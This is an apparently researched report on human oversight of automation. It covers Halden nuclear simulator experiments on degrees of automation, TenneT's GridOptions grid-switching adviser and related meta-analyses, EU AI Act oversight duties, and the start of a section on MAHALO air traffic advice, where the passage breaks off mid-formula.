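Designers can keep operators ready to take over by showing them more of what the automation is doing or by automating less. The "lumberjack" model takes its name from the saying about trees that the taller they are, the harder they fall. It turns Bainbridge's warning into the prediction that, as automation does more of the work, routine performance will improve and workload will fall, but operators will lose situation awareness and cope worse when the automation fails.

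Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages described earlier, from acquiring information to acting on it, or if it extended to a later stage. For each experiment they then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, between the degree of automation and each outcome:

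tau = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N* × *U*)

Here *N* is the number of pairs of designs in the experiment, and *U* is the number of pairs whose results differed significantly. *C* is the number of those significantly different pairs in which the more automated design scored higher, and *D* is the number in which it scored lower. For example, suppose people take over significantly worse from the most automated of three designs than from either of the other two, which do not differ significantly from each other. Then *N* is 3, *U* is 2, *C* is 0 and *D* is 2, so tau is −2/√6, or about −0.82. An experiment with no significant differences counted as zero.

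| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task during routine work | 8 | +0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All five averages were in the direction the model predicts, and the benefit for routine performance was by far the clearest. Even with one-sided tests, which look only for effects in the predicted direction, the result for situation awareness barely reached the usual significance threshold, and the result for workload just missed it. Four of the eleven experiments on situation awareness found no effect, and two found that situation awareness improved with more automation.

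The meta-analysis is best known for its advice that people should keep some part in choosing actions if takeover matters. Onnasch and colleagues drew this conclusion from six experiments whose designs crossed the boundary between analysing information and selecting an action. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The advice is sensible, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and both experiments came from a group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors.

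### A stuck valve in four versions

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used only students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore looked for the lumberjack pattern among licensed reactor crews. Their data came from a 2002 experiment on HAMBO, in which eight crews used a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, starting with a manual version.

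Each of the four scenarios began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve, the block valve, behind the stuck one. Later a disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump, opened the relief valves again. Finally the reactor shut down automatically, and the crew again had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. Each scenario used a different valve and a different disturbance.

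The degree of automation had no significant effect on how fast or how well the crews dealt with the failure, or on their workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts, and this trend accounted for about 30% of the variation in the scores. But the more automated the procedures were, the worse the operators rated their cooperation with the automation and the more they felt out of the loop.

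Other Halden data also did not show the expected harm. Jamieson and Skraaning describe how researchers searched the 2009 start-up experiment for moments when a crew had lost touch with the plant. Their evidence included performance scores, video, interviews and a button that an expert pressed whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crew was in the loop. After experts examined the 17 closely, the researchers concluded that the predicted deterioration was absent.

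An experiment in 2002 on a French simulator partly fits the model. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The experiment is weak evidence about expert crews because the participants worked alone, did not have to use the procedure system and were mostly engineers, although a table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators.

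### The dispute over the result

Researchers were already arguing before the 2020 paper about whether levels of automation are a useful idea. David Kaber, who had run some of the early experiments, defended the idea in a position paper. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Kaber accepted that the results were inconsistent but argued that the models were useful, that designers had nothing better, and that researchers should make them more detailed. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly is not useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it.

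Their best evidence comes from people who had tried to use the levels. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy, then dropped the policies after trying them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust in many combinations, which do not fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

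Halden had a similar difficulty with its own scenarios. In a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six scenarios by how automated the work was. The researchers later tried to reproduce that order from the simulator's records, using how many automatic devices had acted, for how long, and how much the crew had done by hand. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used. In a working plant, the amount of automation depends on what is happening, so it is hard to separate its effects from those of the task. This is a good argument against assigning a whole plant to one level of automation, but a weaker one against comparing two versions of one tool on the same task, as the 2002 experiment did.

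Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the 2002 experiment had not tested their model. Their strongest objection concerns the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important and still wrongly believe that the valve is shut, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. A questionnaire at the end also cannot show what operators understood when the fault first appeared. The Halden researchers chose this measure to avoid interrupting the crews, which is an advantage in a realistic simulation. Still, the result shows only that crews with more automation were better at recognising what mattered, not that they knew more about the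 state of the plant.

Wickens and colleagues also objected to the small number of crews. With eight crews, a simple comparison between two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between the versions for individual crews. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered this and the other criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series and still found no sign of an effect on response time or task performance. This makes a large penalty unlikely for this kind of work, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

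Small samples also weaken the wider case against the model. Jamieson and Skraaning collected the studies with non-student participants and found mostly zeros, but in this method a zero means only that no difference was statistically significant. One of those studies had six participants, and another had three in each condition. In a third, with 20 air traffic controllers, performance after the automation failed was somewhat worse than manual performance, but not significantly so. These studies are too small to show that the problem does not affect experts.

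The experiment did not measure routine performance either, so it could test only half of the predicted trade-off. Wickens and colleagues also thought that the researchers had dismissed the operators' ratings too readily. The operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, but they may also have noticed a loss of control that a study of eight crews was too small to detect in performance scores.

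Small samples could explain why a modest harm did not appear, but they do not easily explain why the awareness scores rose. The scores may have risen because a crew that does not have to execute every step of a valve test has more time to look at the rest of the plant, much as Johannsen and Rouse suspected that an autopilot freed pilots to think. Many laboratory tasks offer little else to understand, so a person whose job has been automated may just stop paying attention. Training probably matters too, because licensed operators learn to keep checking a plant even when it seems to be running well. The lumberjack model is therefore a reasonable warning about what can go wrong, but not yet a reliable way to choose the degree of automation for a control room.

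### Faults that automation hides

One objection from Wickens and colleagues concerned what counts as an automation failure. They pointed out that the relief valve had failed while the procedure software had worked. In their view, a proper test needed the software itself to fail, for instance by recommending a wrong step. The Halden researchers thought this definition far too narrow, because operators often lose the help of automation that is working exactly as designed.

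They set out a broader classification in 2023, in Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). A full version appears in a talk by Skraaning (2024), *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*:

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | The automation itself breaks down | A programming error, faulty hardware, a loss of power |
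| Systemic | The automation works, but not with the rest of the plant | It acts on a bad sensor, conceals a broken component, or works against another automatic system |
| Interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people who use it | Hidden modes, misleading advice, an operator action that the automation wrongly blocks |
| Human or organisational slip | People set up or use the automation wrongly | A faulty setting caused by a confusing screen, inadequate training, an unsuitable company policy |

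The chemical reactor with fouled cooling pipes was a case of systemic failure, and something similar could happen in the pressuriser of a pressurised-water reactor. In this invented case, the pressuriser contains water and steam at about 345 °C. Electric heaters raise the pressure, and a cool spray lowers it. One night the spray valve does not close completely, and reactor water at 290 °C leaks in. Each kilogram of it needs about 345 kilojoules of heat to reach boiling point, so the automatic controller turns up the heaters:

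heater power = normal power + leak rate × 345 kJ/kg

Suppose the heaters normally run at 200 kilowatts and can deliver up to 1,000. A leak of 1 kilogram per second raises their power to 545 kilowatts, and a leak of 2 raises it to 890. Meanwhile, the pressure gauge shows its usual value. At about 2.3 kilograms per second, the heaters reach their limit. If the leak grows further, the pressure falls until the protection system shuts down the reactor.

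The heater controller worked correctly. If it had lost power, the failure would have been elementary, and the crew would have seen the pressure change soon afterwards. If it had switched to a different target pressure without showing it, that would have been an interaction breakdown. An operator who entered the wrong target on a confusing screen would have made a slip. These problems need different remedies. Backup power for the controller would not fix the leaking valve, but a display that compared the heaters' power with the normal figure for those conditions could reveal the leak early. Such component-level information helped crews in the first two transparency experiments.

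Skraaning also counts the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as systemic failures, since MCAS worked as designed but acted on a false reading. Researchers seldom simulate systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez could classify 93 simulated failures from experiments on automated driving, but only two studies had used systemic ones. Much of what researchers know about takeover therefore comes from experiments in which the automation stops or reaches its limits at a moment the experimenter has chosen. The operator in the pressuriser case has a harder task, because the automation still appears to be running.

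The categories overlap. For example, a wrong setting caused by a confusing interface could be a slip or an interaction breakdown. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) propose four different classes, based on how people and automation interact. Landman's earlier experiments with pilots suggest that instructors could use either scheme to choose exercises from every class, so that trainees do not practise only on automation that switches itself off.

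Nobody has yet shown that operators respond differently to the different types of failure. Halden is testing this with a simulator of a small modular reactor. The set-up has a single reactor unit and the displays that came with the simulator, and operators work through the scenarios alone. Skraaning describes scenarios in which automation follows its programmed goals without detecting a fault in the plant, masks the fault from the operator, and counteracts other automatic systems. The researchers want to know how much these failures impair performance before they test remedies. The October 2024 talk set out this plan and reported no results.

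### Novices, former operators and licensed crews

Testing operators one at a time is cheaper than bringing in whole crews, but it leaves out teamwork. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) compared ratings of how well crews thought together with the time they took to diagnose a fault. In a standard scenario, there was almost no correlation (0.01). In a complex scenario, where one problem masked another, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that crews with higher ratings tended to diagnose the fault sooner. The small-reactor studies examine hidden faults of this kind, and testing operators alone cannot show how a crew would handle them.

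Bye also describes an experiment in which the aid itself failed, as defenders of the lumberjack model had wanted. The computerised procedures checked the plant automatically and marked each requirement with a green tick or a red cross, but some marks were wrong. Participants without operating licences, tested at a training centre, noticed when the software put a cross against a requirement that the plant had met, but missed the more dangerous error of a tick against one that it had not met. In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and did not miss the wrong ticks.

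Bye attributes the difference to the plant's way of working, which its rules prescribe and its training reinforces, so the result may not hold for experts at other plants, which might train their crews to rely on the ticks. Bye also asks how checking everything affects the crew's workload. If the crew has to repeat every check, the software saves little time, and a supervisor who is short of time may be tempted to stop checking. Researchers should therefore repeat the test under pressure, with several faults developing at once.

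The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Human Performance Test Facility research programme deliberately uses people with different amounts of experience. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) explain that much of the agency's guidance on control rooms rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. Licensed operators are hard to recruit, and they can solve the same problem in many ways, which makes their results difficult to compare. The first three experiments gave novices simplified tasks, and a fourth gave former licensed operators similar tasks on a full-scale simulator. To keep the sessions alike, a formerly licensed member of the research team played the crew's supervisor.

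Two later experiments compared automation that waits for the operator's approval with automation that acts unless the operator objects. More automation did not consistently reduce workload, although the experiments compared only two intermediate levels. In some scenarios, participants felt more time pressure when the software would act without their approval, especially during simpler tasks. They responded faster in only some conditions. Their trust in the two versions did not differ significantly overall, but their prior attitudes to automation predicted how they used and judged it. Brain and heart measurements detected some effects that questionnaires had missed.

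A simplified simulator suits such comparisons. It can show whether people find a reading faster in one layout than in another, or whether having to veto an action is more tiring than having to approve it. Researchers can run enough participants to detect moderate differences, which Halden rarely can. But a researcher who plays the supervisor controls the teamwork that mattered most in Halden's complex scenario. Novices also have no plant routines to fall back on, so how often they miss a false tick is a poor estimate of how often crews in a working control room would.

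Halden's two tests of false ticks differed in the participants' licences, the site and the working rules, so they cannot show which difference protected the crew. Researchers could separate these effects by giving novices, former operators and licensed crews the same false tick on the same simulator, then repeating the test after teaching the novices the plant's rule to check every step. If the trained novices caught most of the false ticks, the protection would come mainly from the rule, and a plant could lose it by changing its procedures. If they still missed them, the protection would come more from experience, which takes years to replace.

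## TenneT's GridOptions: an AI adviser in a power grid control room

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, gives its senior operators GridOptions, a tool that proposes ways of switching the grid to keep lines from overloading. It is one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room. Unlike Halden's crews, who worked on simulators, TenneT's operators use the tool to plan real days of operation. They choose the plan and arrange all the switching themselves, which puts GridOptions at Level 1 of EASA's scheme.

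### Congestion and the N-1 rule

A power line heats up as it carries more current, and an overheated line can sag into trees or suffer damage. Congestion occurs when the flow on a line would exceed what it can safely carry. Operators cannot simply send the excess another way, because power divides among all the connected paths according to their electrical properties. TenneT introduced GridOptions on a part of its 110-kilovolt grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks, which produce flows operators are not used to. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, reports that congestion has already led to refused connections and postponed maintenance in the Netherlands.

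The grid must also survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a transformer. This is the N-1 rule. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and share a flow of 140. Each carries 70, well within its limit, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 140. No present reading looks wrong, yet the grid is already breaking the rule. To check a whole network, software removes each element in turn, recalculates the flows and keeps the worst result:

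N-1 loading = highest value of (flow after an outage ÷ line's limit), over all lines and all single outages

In this example it is 140%. Operators can pay power plants to change their output, which is expensive, or change how the lines connect, which costs very little. Inside a substation, lines, power plants and customers connect to metal conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Suppose a solar park producing 90 megawatts and a wind farm producing 110 feed the same substation. A short line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 60% of the total, or 120 megawatts. If operators open the coupler so that the solar park feeds only the short line and the wind farm only a longer one, the short line carries 90 megawatts.

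But each source now depends on a single line, so losing that line would cut it off. GridOptions therefore excludes arrangements that leave a separated busbar with fewer than two lines or transformers, or that would let any single outage isolate part of the network.

### How the software finds its plans

A plan sets the grid's arrangement for each hour of a day. The first version of GridOptions covers nine substations and allows at most three open couplers at once, which still leaves far too many plans for a person to examine. The software first quickly estimates the normal and N-1 loading of every permitted arrangement in every hour. It then keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest stretches, while ensuring that each hour has several to choose from.

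Next it looks for the best route through the day, moving from one arrangement to another or staying put. Each route has a cost, which in simplified form is

cost = *a* × peak loading + *b* × number of changes

Suppose plan X peaks at 95% and changes the grid four times, while plan Y peaks at 99% and changes it once. The lower score wins. If *a*, the weight on the peak, and *b*, the weight on the number of changes, are both 1, X scores 99 and Y scores 100, so X wins. If *b* is 2, X scores 103 and Y scores 101, so Y wins. The real formula has five terms, including ones for open couplers and the switching needed for each change. The software draws many random sets of weights to collect plans that suit different priorities. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks the best few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in all. TenneT's standard simulation program then checks these more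 accurately.

The operator sees a table listing each plan's hourly loading, open couplers and substations to change. The design follows an approach called evaluative AI, in which software offers evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. GridOptions does this to a limited extent, since the table can show, for example, that a plan lowers the loading but requires more switching. However, every plan relies on the same forecast, so the operator cannot tell from comparing them whether the forecast is wrong.

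In the first deployment, TenneT used a fixed shortlist of plans and recalculated their effects for each new day. Engineers would update the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. The fixed list saved computing time and spared operators from having to understand a new set of plans every evening, which is in the spirit of Bainbridge's advice to use methods that the person can follow. Viebahn and colleagues report calculated reductions of 10–20% in the loading of congested lines, often from fairly simple plans. They left a detailed analysis of many congested days for later.

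A varied list of plans can still omit the best one. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) exhaustively searched the switching plans for one very congested day, within fixed limits on open couplers and changes. With every coupler closed, N-1 loading reached 144%. The search found 83 distinct trade-offs in less than three minutes, not counting the preparatory flow calculations, and some of these plans cut the loading to about 80%. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans by combining and altering them, found at most 9 of the 83 and none that kept loading below 100%. An operator choosing from the evolutionary algorithm's list might have concluded that switching alone could not solve the problem.

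Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare GridOptions itself with the exhaustive search. They used a simplified flow model and assumed a perfect forecast, and their measures omit some of what operators care about. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed arrangements to an operator and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules for the software. This is a good way to use operators' knowledge, although it captures only the operator's objections to the plans in the sample.

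### One evening with the tool

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes in 20 steps how TenneT's operators work with GridOptions. This example follows that sequence, but its figures are invented.

On Monday evening an operator opens the tool and selects Tuesday's data. The overview shows the default plan, with every coupler closed. Its N-1 figures are red from 8:00 to 11:00 and peak at 118%. The operator opens a more detailed table and finds that one line would overload if its neighbour failed, while another would come close to overloading.

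The operator decides that the grid needs switching and adds the alternative plans to the overview. One opens couplers at two substations before the morning peak and limits the loading to 97%. Another lowers it to 88% but changes the grid four times. The operator prefers the simpler plan and checks its detailed table to make sure it doesn't just move the problem to another line. A drawing of each substation shows which switches to change, and the operator arranges the work with colleagues.

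Choosing the data is the only action in the sequence that affects everything the operator sees afterwards. If the operator picked an outdated forecast, all the later tables would be consistent with each other but wrong. Some operators skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches a plan involved. Skipping them is reasonable when the list of plans is short and stable, but the habit could become dangerous if TenneT revised a familiar plan or offered new ones every day.

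### The 2025 evaluation

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in the evaluation, one at a time, in the control room. They filled in a questionnaire on trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often.

Three of the eight came back for a second session, where the researchers recorded them carrying out broader tasks freely. The researchers chose two for their excellent results in the first session and the third for a weaker result.

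| Measure | Operators | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower means less) | 3 | 0.0 |
| Similarity between operators' steps | 3 | 99.3 |

The eight people tested were the tool's whole user population, so the task scores describe TenneT's operators well despite the small sample. The usability and workload scores are much weaker evidence because they come from three people, two of whom had already shown that they found the tool easy. A workload of exactly zero on the NASA-TLX scales suggests that the exercise made almost no demands. It gives little indication of the workload on an evening when the forecast changes, two lines are out for maintenance and the telephone keeps ringing.

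It is hard to tell whether the trust score of 69.2 is too high or too low without knowing how often the tool's plans are sound and how often they rely on bad forecasts. In the questionnaire, the operators reported little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but were positive about their potential.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the AI never gave a less than ideal solution in their test. The participants also made few mistakes, so the study could not show how well they would recover from one. Nobody knows whether TenneT's operators would catch a bad plan, as Halden's licensed crew caught false green ticks, or miss it, as the unlicensed participants did. An experimenter could find out by entering an incorrect line limit, or a plan that needs a switch under repair, and recording whether the operators notice before they adopt the plan.

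In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) describe a method that measures more than opinions. They worked with a neural network that recommends actions to US grid operators. They measured how long a person took to resolve a problem, how much the person changed the grid and how far the grid remained outside its limits. They also recorded trust, perceived workload and variation in heartbeat, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. But they tried the method on only one pilot participant, so the paper is more useful as a plan for an experiment than as evidence about advisers.

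### Whether people and AI do better together

An operator can find a tool easy to use and still make worse decisions with it than the software would make alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *c* × (average score together − average score of the comparison) / *s*

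Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *c* is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one study, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

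The effect has lasted into the era of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. The effect size for people working with AI was 0.53 compared with people alone, and −0.35 compared with whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure is based on much less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 effects measured the AI alone. The researchers' checks of the agents' work were also small. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this was a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

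Most of these experiments were unlike grid control. Many used crowdworkers or students, and in most of the decision tasks in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each made a complete decision about the same case. In GridOptions, the software searches a huge number of arrangements and the operator chooses among the results. The software would probably beat any operator on N-1 loading alone. But the operator may know that a switch has been sticking or that a maintenance crew is running late, and then the two together could do better than either alone. The meta-analyses are a good reason to test this, though they are a poor basis for predicting the result. TenneT could compare plans chosen by operators without the tool, by the tool's own ranking and by operators using the tool, then judge all three against what happened on the grid the next day.

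The losses may also have occurred because participants had no chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were given the right answer after each case in only 10. When participants received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), although the data were also compatible with no benefit. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. A further meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that explanations added little to the benefit of AI advice alone.

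If feedback does matter, grid operators have a serious problem, because live work gives them little of it. On most days no important line fails, so a day that broke the N-1 rule looks the same as one that respected it, and an operator could choose weak plans for years without seeing a bad result. Live work also never shows what would have happened under the plans the operator rejected. A simulator can trip the line that the operator's plan left exposed, and it can replay the day with a different plan.

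### A redesign for two-way work

GridOptions gives operators information and plans, but operators can respond only by choosing a plan. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version in which operators can steer the search for plans. They based it on two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning aloud. As the hour of operation approaches, forecasts become more certain but operators have less time to act, so the designers want a different way of working for each period.

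In real-time use, the operator turns to GridOptions when a line has failed and the grid may not withstand the loss of another. The operator tells the software which region to work on and gives it less than five minutes. It returns a few options with their trade-offs, and the operator adopts one. Limiting the search to one region makes it faster, but an operator who has misjudged where the problem is will get good options for the wrong region.

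The operator and the software build a plan in layers within the day. The operator might fix the arrangement of one substation that appears in most of the good plans, then ask for the best arrangement of a second substation. If some congestion remains, the operator fixes both and searches again. The result is a set of actions to take in stages as the forecast becomes clearer. The software keeps recalculating and alerts the operator if the plan stops working.

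A day ahead, several weather forecasts may predict congestion in different places. The operator picks two that differ, asks for plans for each, and has the software test each set of plans against the other forecast. A plan that works for both is worth keeping, but the operator may reasonably wait before committing to it.

The proposed screen has a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead. Below it are the plans the operator has saved and a record of every search they have requested. The design would meet the broad definition of human-machine teaming, because operators could redirect the software as well as receive its advice. They would also get practice in forming their own plans, which the present tool does not require. But the screen is only a design, and Koster and colleagues report no test with users. Three layers of saved plans and repeated searches could easily take more effort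 than reading one table, so the present tool's near-zero workload score should not be applied to the new design.

### AI4REALNET

The redesign and the 2025 evaluation both received money from AI4REALNET, a research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and has a budget of about €4 million. It uses the open-source simulators Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Researchers can train software in these simulators and then introduce faults or simulated cyberattacks without endangering anyone.

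*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes three modes of control. In AI-assisted full human control, the software may analyse and recommend, but people carry out every action, as with GridOptions. In joint decision-making, both can observe, decide and act, so each has to know what the other is doing. In full AI-based control, software handles whole functions automatically and the operator coordinates them, taking back finer control if something fails. Under this framework, designers could move GridOptions beyond the first mode only after it has proved reliable and understandable. Full AI-based control would make Bainbridge's problem acute again, because an operator who otherwise only coordinates functions would have to intervene in their details during a fault.

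The framework also lists four ways in which an interface could help people learn as they work:

| Method | What the interface does | How it might work in GridOptions |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Makes the AI's help understandable | Show the advantages and disadvantages of each plan side by side |
| Exploration | Lets the operator investigate | Let the operator enter a plan and compare it with the software's |
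| Animation | Prompts the operator to think or contribute | Give an alert when a plan is new, and ask whether it fits what the operator knows |
| Mirroring | Shows the operator's own habits | Point out which kinds of plan the operator tends to choose |

GridOptions already offers some transparency, but the other three rows describe proposals. Exploration looks the most promising, because an operator who commits to a plan before seeing the software's list gets practice and can then compare the plan with the listed options.

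Mirroring would require a profile of each operator's working style. If the records show that an operator nearly always picks the plan with the fewest changes, even when it leaves a line at 99% of its limit, the interface could point this out and let the operator decide whether the habit is sensible. An adviser fitted to individual style, which the MAHALO project tried with air traffic controllers, would instead offer more plans of the kind the operator already likes. Mirroring is the safer use of the same information, as long as operators trust their employer not to use the profile to rate them.

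CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official progress report to September 2025, describes visual what-if tools, 12 test scenarios, 62 performance measures and protocols for assessing workload and trust, but gives no results from operators. In February 2026, Bessa's *AINETUS* presented an open-source grid assistant that grew out of the project and includes software that tries to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. The developers planned to combine the assistant's parts that April at RTE, the French grid operator. The project does not appear to have published any trial of the combined system with working operators since then. The failure-prediction software deserves an early test, because warnings that come too late or too often would leave operators no better prepared.

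RTE is also trying out language models. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe AI agents that turn a written request into a series of grid simulations. An expert approves the plan and reviews the results. In early tests, an agent completed an N-1 analysis on standard test networks and on full-size French ones. Picault and Goubet want each user's profile and role to determine which tools the agent can use. Beginners would get guided, restricted actions, experts would have direct control, and people who operate the grid could not use the planners' tools for changing its structure.

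They also expect the agents to help train newcomers, whom busy experts have little time to teach. A beginner could try many more cases this way. But if the agent chooses the simulation, runs it and summarises the result, the beginner may learn how to ask for a study without learning how the grid behaves. Asking trainees to predict the result before the agent runs the simulation would be an easy safeguard. Picault and Goubet plan studies with users but have not yet reported any.

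### Simulator training after the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. without the company's operators realising. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. The regional coordinator's software for checking the N-1 rule was also out of action for much of the afternoon, so nobody saw clearly how vulnerable the grid had become. Other lines then overloaded one after another.

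A joint US-Canadian investigation listed poor situation awareness among the main causes and called for better operator training. In 2004 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) called for at least five days a year of emergency training and drills using realistic simulations. This later became part of a mandatory standard, PER-005, whose first version required 32 hours of emergency training a year. The current version, PER-005-2, requires companies to identify the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, design training around them and verify that their operators can do them. Companies that manage the operating limits most likely to cause cascading outages if exceeded must also use a simulator or other technology that reproduces how the grid behaves in an emergency.

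These rules are looser than those for reactor operators. NERC certifies grid operators through a written examination, without a government examiner watching each of them handle a simulated emergency. The standard requires training but does not measure how well it transfers to a real blackout. The 2003 blackout suggests an exercise that every control room with an AI adviser should run, in which the adviser keeps displaying yesterday's data while lines fail and the crew has to notice that the data is out of date.

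### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing the electricity supply. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

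Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which here would be the grid company. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. For critical infrastructure they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use by then will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities. The amendment also softened organisations' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to take measures to support that understanding. Mondaq's *The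 AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that those using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

GridOptions may not fall under these rules. It plans switching a day ahead and does not protect equipment directly, so a lawyer could argue that it is not a safety component. The first version finds its plans by calculating power flows and shortest routes, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some conventional optimisation from the legal definition of AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote that a full risk assessment was the necessary first step. A redesigned tool that learned from operators and acted alongside them would be much more likely to fall under the rules.

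The Act sets no standard for how often a competent overseer should catch bad advice, so a company could offer high usability scores and completed training as evidence of oversight. Neither shows that its operators resist automation bias. A trial with deliberately flawed plans would test this directly, and TenneT could run one with its eight senior operators well before December 2027.

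## MAHALO: advice matched to the individual air traffic controller

MAHALO, a European project that ended in November 2022, tested strategic conformance with working air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden. Strategic conformance means matching advice to each person's own way of solving a problem, whereas GridOptions shows every TenneT operator the same list of plans. MAHALO built on an earlier project called MUFASA. In both projects, the software proposed solutions and the controller decided, while in Project Bluebird AI agents direct the traffic themselves.

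### Two safe solutions to one conflict

Controllers of high-altitude airspace keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will break both limits unless someone acts. Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, at the same height and at 480 knots, and both will reach the same point at the same moment. B is approaching from A's right. If a controller turns one or both of them to the right, they will pass at a distance of about

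closest distance = *D* × sin((turn of A + turn of B) / 2)

where *D* is the distance between them when they turn.

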